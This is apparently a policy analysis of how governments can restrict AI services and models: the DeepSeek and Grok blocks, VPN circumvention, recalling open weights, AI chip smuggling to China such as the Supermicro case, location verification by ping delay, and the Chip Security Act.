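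DeepSeek replied that it had itself removed the app, had never entered the Italian market and was not subject to European law. On 30 January the Garante used Article 58(2)(f) again, this time to impose a "definitive" limitation. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025), records that the website still worked and that existing users could still log in. The Garante threatened fines and criminal penalties, but according to Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), DeepSeek has no establishment outside China, so Italy had no local subsidiary to fine.

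The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced that it had blocked DeepSeek. More than ten months later, on 10 December 2025, Italy's competition authority, AGCM, recorded a test in which the chatbot replied to someone who greeted it in Italian.

AGCM was separately investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be wrong. The company cooperated by attending a hearing and offering to add Italian warnings, translate its terms of use and work on reducing errors. AGCM accepted the offer. According to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026), it could reopen the case and fine DeepSeek up to €10 million if the company didn't make the changes. DeepSeek probably responded differently to the two regulators because adding a warning banner was easy, while obeying the Garante meant leaving the country.

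DeepSeek also promised to show the Italian terms to users with Italian internet addresses. A company that can recognise those addresses can block them, so DeepSeek probably could have carried out most of the Garante's order.

### App stores, payments and cloud hosts

Berlin's regulator tried to act against DeepSeek through Apple and Google, which have European offices. On 6 May, the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores or stop unlawfully sending personal data to China. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. That article requires platforms to review such reports but leaves the decision to them. The app was still available in August. Google had said it did not intend to remove it and Apple had not answered, according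 to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should judge complicated privacy disputes. That objection is fair, but it applies more to requests than to binding orders. If a court had already ruled the app illegal, Apple would only have to remove it. Removal would stop new downloads, but existing copies would keep working, as they did in Italy.

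Cutting off payments works only against a service that charges. AGCM notes that DeepSeek offered its chatbot free and ran no advertising campaigns in Italy, so a ban on paying it would not have affected ordinary users. The foreign company selling access to Heron Mini would be more vulnerable, because banks and card networks have local offices and already block payments to sanctioned firms. It could make the service free or collect money another way, but it would probably lose most of its business customers.

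If the company rents its chips, the regulator can also ask the cloud provider to cut it off. Amazon cut off Fable 5 within hours when Anthropic asked. But few countries have suitable data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs. Most governments would therefore be asking a foreign company to switch off machines in a third country. They would have some influence if that company also did business locally, but very little if the operator owned its servers.

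### Blocking the service at the network

A government can also order internet providers to stop carrying traffic to a service. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the Garante wrote to an association of Italian providers about DeepSeek, but no law let it demand a block, and the association's members did not impose one. Italy had laws that allowed such orders for pirated football and illegal betting, but not for privacy violations.

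Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had the powers Italy lacked. In January 2026 all three blocked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised fake images of real women and children. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, attributes how quickly they acted partly to their experience of blocking sites for things like pornography, gambling and illegal sales.

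Indonesia acted first, suspending Grok on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that forbids online services to contain or spread prohibited material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. Malaysia's regulator had sent notices to X, the social network that includes Grok, and to xAI on 3 and 8 January. It found X's replies inadequate because they relied on users to report abuse, Bernama reports. The communications minister told parliament that internet providers had then been told to restrict Grok on the web and on phones (The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026)). In the Philippines, the telecoms regulator blocked Grok within 24 hours of being asked to, according to BitPinas' *CICC to Lift Ban on Grok AI*.

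All three governments restored access after the company made promises. Malaysia first confirmed that new safeguards were in place (Wong, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*, 2026). The Philippines lifted its ban after several agencies carried out a technical assessment (Newsbytes.PH, *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments*, 2026). Indonesia restored access "conditionally" (AFP, *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026), and an official told The Jakarta Post that the government would keep checking X's measures (*Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026).

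| | Legal basis | Time to effect | What the action blocked | What stayed available | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | About two days | The service, through OpenAI's own block | Access through foreign connections | OpenAI made changes and reopened after four weeks |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | The same article | The app went a day before the order | New downloads of the app | The website, existing accounts | The chatbot still answered in December 2025 |
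| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, Article 9 | Ordered on 10 January | Grok | X | Conditional return on 1 February |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act, including Section 233 | Eight days after the first notice | Grok | X | Lifted on 23 January |
| Grok, Philippines, 2026 | Officials treated the image feature as a cybercrime | Within 24 hours | Grok | X | Lifted on 21 January |

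The effect of the blocks is hard to judge because X might have changed Grok anyway. Several governments were putting pressure on X, including the European Commission, which opened a formal investigation that month (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). But the blocks did make restoring service conditional on new safeguards, which the Garante never managed with DeepSeek.

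Network blocks are also imprecise. Because websites encrypt their traffic, a provider can usually see which site a customer visits but not what the customer does there. It can block Grok's own website, but to block Grok inside X it needs X's help or has to block the whole social network. Malaysia's minister said the restriction did not extend to all of X, according to Bernama (2026).

### How many people get around a block

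The best measurements of evasion come from Italy's ChatGPT ban, which users could get around with a virtual private network (VPN) that made their connection appear to come from another country. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Google's index of Italian searches about VPNs was 52 percentage points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it for the week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 10%, while use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

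These figures show that people quickly started looking for a way around the ban, but not how many found one. Someone who searches for a VPN may never install it, and few people use Tor.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also followed more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. The paper's summary calls this a 50% fall in output, which overstates the result because the paper's broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the recovery came from people getting around the ban, though some may simply have postponed a release or managed without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) found a smaller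 immediate fall in productivity, 8.7%, and notes that circumvention would make such an estimate too low.

Whether a block that people can bypass is worth having depends on who causes the harm. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may give up if it takes twenty minutes to find a way in, so blocking Grok could have prevented many of the images. Blocking Heron Mini would not stop someone planning to attack a power grid with it, because they would take the trouble to set up a VPN.

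### Organisations that use the system

Hospitals, banks and engineering firms have local premises, and often licences they could lose. A regulator with no power over the foreign service can still forbid them to use it, and can inspect their records. This would probably end most commercial use of Heron Mini in the country, since a large company has little reason to risk prosecution for a slightly better chatbot.

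A legal ban would not end all use of an AI system. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employer had prohibited. That figure includes organisations that only suspected such use, and a legal ban would carry more weight than an office policy. Still, an employer's promise that nobody uses a banned system needs checking.

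### What a recall means once the weights are public

Recalling published weights does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, whereas in a car recall the maker contacts the owners and repairs the cars or takes them back.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request the recall of a general-purpose model and does not distinguish between these cases. For Heron Mini, a recall could require Marlowe to take down its download page and warn the customers it knows about. With suitable legal powers, authorities could also order the large model repositories to delete their copies and cloud companies to stop offering the model. These are all identifiable companies that a court can punish. Stopping unidentified people from using their copies would require a general ban on possessing or using the model. The police would have to enforce that ban under a law that makes possession or use an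 offence.

Suppose 20,000 people downloaded Heron Mini during its month online, and 99% of them delete it when asked. Two hundred people still have a copy, and any of them can make thousands more.

Repositories also have trouble detecting altered versions. Gomes reports that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that users were increasingly publishing modified ones. A filter that looks for the exact Heron Mini file will miss a retrained or compressed version. To catch those, the repository would have to test what uploaded models can do, which is expensive at that scale.

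A recall is still worth attempting because it hinders casual users and gives businesses a clear reason to stop. It works much better in the first hour than after a month.

### The chips that one copy needs

If authorities cannot retrieve the copies, they might look for the machines that run them. The largest open models need machines with a lot of memory. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Barnett gives a similar figure, about a terabyte, for the top open models. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory.

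1,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.1

One running copy therefore needs eight chips, the number in a standard AI server. Together they have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves some room for users' conversations. If the weights are compressed to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, they take up 500 gigabytes and fit on four chips. People willing to wait longer for answers can use fewer chips.

A server of this kind draws roughly ten kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car, which is too little to stand out in satellite images or electricity records. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, which may be needed to train a frontier model, contains the equivalent of 12,500 of these servers. An inspector looking for one forbidden copy would have to find a single server, which could be in any building with a decent power supply. Sales records and cloud logs would help, but the most useful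 evidence would probably be a tip from somebody who knew about the copy.

Large-scale use is easier to find. If one server can run 50 agents, an attacker who wants 10,000 needs 200 servers and about two megawatts of power, which means a small data centre or a very noticeable cloud bill.

Smaller models are harder to stop. Gomes points to the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with compressed versions for local use, and to free programs that run such models on consumer hardware. A model with 30 billion weights at half a byte each takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming card. If Heron Mini were that small, looking for the chips running it would mean searching people's homes.

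### Whether to restrict publication

Nobody can undo a release, so the last reliable chance to stop an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it. This is the main argument for restricting publication.

The other argument is that safeguards on a published model don't last. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts this and cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove the safeguards within minutes.

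Gomes nevertheless argues that restriction may make people less safe. If governments block access to open weights without offering an alternative, people who want them will turn to unofficial copies or foreign providers, and regulators will see less of what they do. Countries without large data centres will depend more on a few American and Chinese companies, because downloading a trained model is one of the few ways they can run capable AI themselves. One country's restrictions can't contain a model published in another. China's DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 despite American export controls on chips. Gomes adds that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, since researchers did it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using the retraining service OpenAI sold.

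That last comparison is limited because OpenAI can inspect the training examples customers send, refuse suspicious ones and withdraw the altered model, while nobody can do this for a copy on a private server. The evidence that restriction pushes people elsewhere is also indirect. Gomes relies partly on chip smuggling and on the Gartner survey of employees' use of public AI tools against company rules. Neither measures what happens when a developer decides not to publish its weights. The continued availability of Kimi K2.7 during the Fable 5 controls suggests that the point about other countries is stronger.

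Gomes would put the controls in hardware instead of restricting access. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie each copy of the most capable models to an approved machine, and lose some functions if they failed to check in on schedule. Older chips would stay outside the system for years. Gomes compares this to phasing out leaded petrol, which also took years and was still worthwhile.

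Replacing old chips gradually is better suited to harms that add up over many users than to a single catastrophic use. Every car that stopped using leaded petrol made the air a little cleaner. But if a model can black out a city, replacing 99% of the old chips may not help much if an attacker needs only eight of the rest.

Gomes also describes a compromise in which governments restrict access but subsidise monitored cloud services for people who would otherwise have downloaded the weights. Gomes discusses this option less than the hardware plan, but it does not require waiting for new chips. It would not give a country the same independence as having its own copy.

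I think the case for restriction is strongest for the first model with a new dangerous ability, and much weaker once someone else has published a comparable one. The leading open models are less than a year behind the closed ones, so holding back Heron Mini might gain several months. That delay would be very useful if power companies spent it using the hosted Heron to find and fix their own weaknesses, but of little use otherwise.

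## Keeping AI chips where their export licences allow

Nobody can recall the copies of a published model, but every copy needs chips to run on, and the best AI chips come from a few companies that governments can regulate. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are meant to limit China's computing power in general, not to stop any particular model. But a government trying to keep chips from people running a banned model would likewise have to decide which chips to restrict, find out who is buying them, and notice when they end up somewhere else.

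### From classification to prosecution

The exporter starts by classifying the product. The Commerce Department's control list puts advanced AI chips under number 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, mainly based on their computing power. Anyone sending either product to China or Hong Kong needs a licence, even if they are sending it on from a third country.

Commerce then decides whether to grant the licence. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) explains that until January 2026 the department's default was to refuse. For some advanced chips it now decides case by case, if the exporter meets conditions on security, testing and production. This change could affect China's supply more than any policing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese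 buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted deliveries of its H200, the most advanced chip it could sell there.

The exporter is also supposed to check who the customer is and what the chips are for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes software that searches corporate filings for hidden links to companies on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations that face special licence requirements. Such a search can identify a customer with these links before the sale, but it can't show whether a respectable customer later resold the chips.

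Commerce sends officials to check on controlled exports. Commerce OIG, the department's internal watchdog, distinguishes pre-licence checks, which come before approval, from post-shipment verifications, in which an official goes to see whether the goods are where they should be. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) puts the total at over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. That total covers every kind of controlled product, including machine tools and software as well as chips.

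If a check or a tip suggests diversion, Commerce can investigate, fine the company or add it to the Entity List. The Justice Department can prosecute, and conspiring to break the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison. These penalties work only on people and companies that American courts can reach or that need to keep buying American goods.

Commerce has few people for this work. In his July testimony to the House, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) said his bureau's enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million, with 25 officials stationed abroad. He called its resources "spread too thin" and asked for 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials abroad. The House amendment counted only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, though that figure and Kessler's 25 may cover different jobs. If those 11 had done all 1,400 checks, each would have done about 127 in a year,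 or one every two working days, often in several countries.

In the largest smuggling case so far, a single customer bought servers worth about 20 times the enforcement unit's annual budget. This suggests the shortage is real, even though an official who is asking for money has a reason to stress it.

Fines have grown much faster than staff, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The three settlements Kessler singled out concerned chipmaking machines, chip-design software, and a mix of micro-electronics and automotive software. None was for smuggling AI chips, where the sellers tend to be front companies with little to lose.

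### Servers said to be worth $2.5 billion

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme.

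A company in Southeast Asia, which the charges call Company-1, ordered the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through its own facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say most of these went on to China, but they give specific dates for only $510 million worth, shipped within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

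Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as Company-1's purchases grew, put shipments on hold and ordered audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, and Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had room for all the machines. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas before a Commerce inspection in December.

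| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The scheme begins, according to the indictment |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | Servers worth $510 million go to China |
| August 2025 | Supermicro's auditors visit the dummy servers |
| December 2025 | A Commerce official inspects some of the same dummies |
| 19 March 2026 | Prosecutors announce the charges |
| October 2026 | Sun pleads guilty |
| 8 September 2027 | The court is due to sentence Sun |

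The charges came in March 2026, about ten months after the shipments of May 2025 and 29 months after the scheme allegedly began. Investigators must have suspected something by December, when they inspected the warehouse, but that was still seven months after the shipments.

The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstructing justice. Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it was a victim of the deception.

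The research group Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At the same price, $510 million would have bought about 16,000, enough for 2,000 servers of eight chips each. Whoever received the chips had ten months to use them before anyone was charged, and could keep running them in China after an arrest in California.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central figure would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

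Epoch reached this figure in two ways. The first estimates how many chips leave legal channels. Epoch listed every case from indictments and news investigations in which chips had allegedly gone missing or gone to China, which totalled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For example, if investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, 100,000 known chips imply 400,000 in all. Epoch ran many simulations with different values for each unknown and got a central estimate of 530,000.

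The second method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch multiplied the estimated number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who deal directly with smugglers. This gave an estimate of 700,000 chips, with an even wider range.

The two results overlap, but both rest on thin evidence. The biggest unknown in the first method is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, and Epoch based its estimate of that share partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch than tax evaders. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the computing power on Epoch's list of allegations.

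Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to settle even a large case. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, in storage or elsewhere, and Epoch's model allows that none reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce investigated for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

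Other estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Taken at face value, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI also used part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions.

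Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries often record trade differently for innocent reasons, but it fits prosecutors' accounts of smuggling through Southeast Asia with false papers.

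Epoch AI estimates the total at about 466,000 individual chips, enough for about 58,000 eight-chip servers. Most of those servers could run at least a compressed copy of Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights. The controls have therefore failed completely as a way to stop anyone in China from running a particular model. They have done better at limiting scale, because a company that has to buy chips through smugglers pays more and gets fewer. Scale matters for training the next model and for serving millions of users.

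### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

The inspectors in the Supermicro case had to rely on stickers to identify servers. A modern AI chip can be identified much more reliably because it holds a secret cryptographic key. The chip can use the key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that chip. A dummy server has no such key, and moving a real server's sticker onto it doesn't give it one.

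Location verification combines this signature with a stopwatch. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, describes a system of "landmark servers", trusted computers in known places. It works in three steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
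3. The server stops timing and checks the signature.

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

d ≤ v·t/2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back.

Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, which gives 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km. In a vacuum it covers about 300,000 km per second, which gives 1,500 km. The larger figure is safer to use, because a cheater could replace part of the cable with a radio link, and radio waves travel through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum.

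A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that a chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that is good enough to rule out China, because Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 1,900 km away and a reply from there would take at least 12.7 milliseconds. If the server is in Hanoi, a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove almost nothing, since the Chinese border is less than 150 km away. The reply would have to arrive within about one millisecond, and ordinary internet connections often take longer than that to cross a city.

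The result depends on four assumptions:

- The landmark server really is where its operator believes it is, and its clock is accurate.
- The random number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the signed answer in advance.
- Only the chip has the key. If someone extracts it, a laptop in Malaysia can answer for a chip in Shenzhen.
- The server doesn't subtract too much for the time the chip needs to sign. If signing takes 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the limit at fibre speed falls to 800 km, but only if nobody can make the chip sign faster.

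Network errors mostly make a chip look farther away than it is. A long cable route or a busy router delays the reply, and a cheat can delay it on purpose, but none of these can make a distant chip look near. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is where it should be, while a slow one is only weak evidence that it isn't. With several landmark servers, a regulator can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

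A chip also has to be switched on and connected to reply. Avellar points out that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This would have mattered in the Supermicro case, because the servers were supposedly in storage. Company-1 could have said they weren't replying because nobody had plugged them in yet. A rule would need to set a date by which every chip must have replied at least once.

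Even a perfectly accurate location check doesn't stop chips from being moved or used. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 1,000 chips, and a month later 950 of them reply from the right place and 50 don't reply. The 50 may be broken, in storage, behind a strict firewall or in Shenzhen, and somebody has to go and look. If they are in Shenzhen, American inspectors can't seize them, and reselling them isn't a crime in China. The US Commerce Department can refuse the buyer's next order, which matters a lot when a smuggling scheme runs for two years, but the chips already in Shenzhen will keep working.

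A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it or for what. A chip that stays in Malaysia can run Heron Mini or process jobs all day for a customer in Beijing.

### Prototypes and Nvidia's own tool

Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia's H100 and that companies already use the underlying signatures commercially. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged that a version needing only new software would soon be feasible. It estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would probably cost under $1 million. Even ten times that would be small next to the price of the chips.

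Other methods are available where pings work badly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a scheme in which chips in the same data centre regularly check that neighbouring chips are still there. A smuggler could not move one chip undetected without moving the whole group. This would help against a data centre that quietly sells some of its chips, but it would help less when an entire shipment goes to the wrong country before anyone installs it.

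In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it presented mainly as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the temperature, power use and health of their chips. Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool could also show where each GPU was, but that it could not disable one and that customers could decline to install it.

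The software became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A small open-source program on each server collects readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also provides attestation, a signed statement that the hardware is genuine and correctly configured. It provides only the readings for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Tom's Hardware describes the location estimate as a combination of such readings and network delays.

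Nvidia first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the tool if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to answer questions in Congress, it announced that all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites in person after delivery, but that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer that fails to comply.

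The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so this is a very small share even if all the covered GPUs are new and powerful. A front company might also escape the requirement by saying it was buying servers for its own use rather than to rent out. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will establish location during a government audit, or when the requirement starts. Those details will determine whether the software can detect customers who lie about where their chips are, or only make reporting easier for honest ones.

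### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make this sort of checking a legal duty. Members of the House introduced it in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The vote came a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the annual defence bill in June, is the fullest recent legislative text. It would require exporters to use a "chip security mechanism" to protect advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, but it doesn't have to be in the chip. The amendment lists three kinds of mechanism and lets the Commerce Department accept others.

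| Mechanism | How it works | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Somebody visits the approved site regularly and counts the chips | The visitor counts dummies |
| Company certificate | An American company, its subsidiary or another approved firm certifies that it still controls every chip | The company is careless or its staff lie |
| Ping | The chip sends a signed reply to a landmark server | The chip is switched off or offline, or someone has copied its key |

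The Commerce Department could require different mechanisms from different countries and companies. For example, it might accept a certificate from Microsoft for a data centre in Ireland but require pings from a new customer in Malaysia. This would be a sensible use of a small staff.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that audits suit data centres that operators deliberately keep off the internet for security. That is a good reason to allow audits there. But the dummy servers were presented at a company audit and a government inspection, so for data centres that are online, an audit that only counts servers would be a poor substitute for a ping. Auditors could fix much of this by choosing machines at random, switching them on and checking that each can produce a signature.

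The timetable is slow. After the bill becomes law, Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to use, 270 days to propose a rule, and one year to issue the final rule and bring the duty into force. If the president signed on 20 December 2026, those deadlines would fall on 18 July, 16 September and 20 December 2027. Edits in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) show that an earlier version gave Commerce only 180 days in all. The same edits loosened the requirement from outfitting the chips with mechanisms to securing them.

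Several other limits matter for anyone who hopes to build on the law:

- It doesn't cover chips inside the United States.
- It doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs new hardware.
- It seems to apply when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so chips already installed overseas could stay outside it for years.
- Commerce can waive the requirements if they harm American competitiveness and national security, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed figures.

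The text would also let Commerce keep a register of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, and make everyone in the supply chain supply the information. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's GPUs were unaccounted for, such a register might have shown it within weeks. The final rule could require companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering. Within two years of enactment, Commerce would have to finish a first study of stronger mechanisms and report the results to Congress, and it could later require those mechanisms.

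### Whether the industry can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that, according to Foster, they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

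This is one politician's recollection, and he wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's later conduct supports him. The company makes foreign customers install software that verifies the location of their chips, so it can hardly maintain that location verification is impossible.

The objection that the system is untested is fairer, because a demonstration on a few H100s doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms across thousands of data centres with different networks and firewalls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale. It also raises a concern about deliberately adding a weakness to every chip. That concern applies much more to chips that someone can switch off remotely than to a timed signature, which existing chips can produce.

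In supporting location checks, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It argues that software checks would still deter large smuggling operations, because a big data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That seems right for smuggling on the scale of the Supermicro case, but less so for somebody who needs only eight chips for one copy of a dangerous model and can spend months on each.

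Cost no longer looks like a strong objection to pings. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found that they were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). They are also the hardest to evade. But the bill requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. If the industry persuades Commerce that pings are not ready, the department can settle for audits and certificates, which would lose most of the benefit.

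### Where the bills stood in early December

On 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reported that day that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to put it in the final version of the defence bill, along with two other chip measures. Negotiators had reportedly changed the three measures very little, but they had not released the text, so the deadlines and exemptions in Huizenga's version may not be the final ones. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had worked with lawmakers on the measures without endorsing them.

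The second measure, the AI Overwatch Act, concerns which chips the government may license. The bill as introduced would have required Commerce to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain sales to China, and would have let Congress block a licence by passing a resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The version in the defence package is stricter. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, while Lau and colleagues describe a draft with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. A flat ban is easier to enforce than a case-by-case policy in one respect, because an inspector who finds a Blackwell chip in China doesn't have to check whether it had a licence.

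The AI Overwatch Act also deals with Chinese companies renting chips abroad, which location checks can't detect. Commerce has already required a licence since 19 November for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence before it begins supplying such a customer from chips it already has. To enforce these rules, Commerce needs to know who the data centre's customers are, but a Chinese company can hide behind a front company when it rents chips, just as it can when it buys them.

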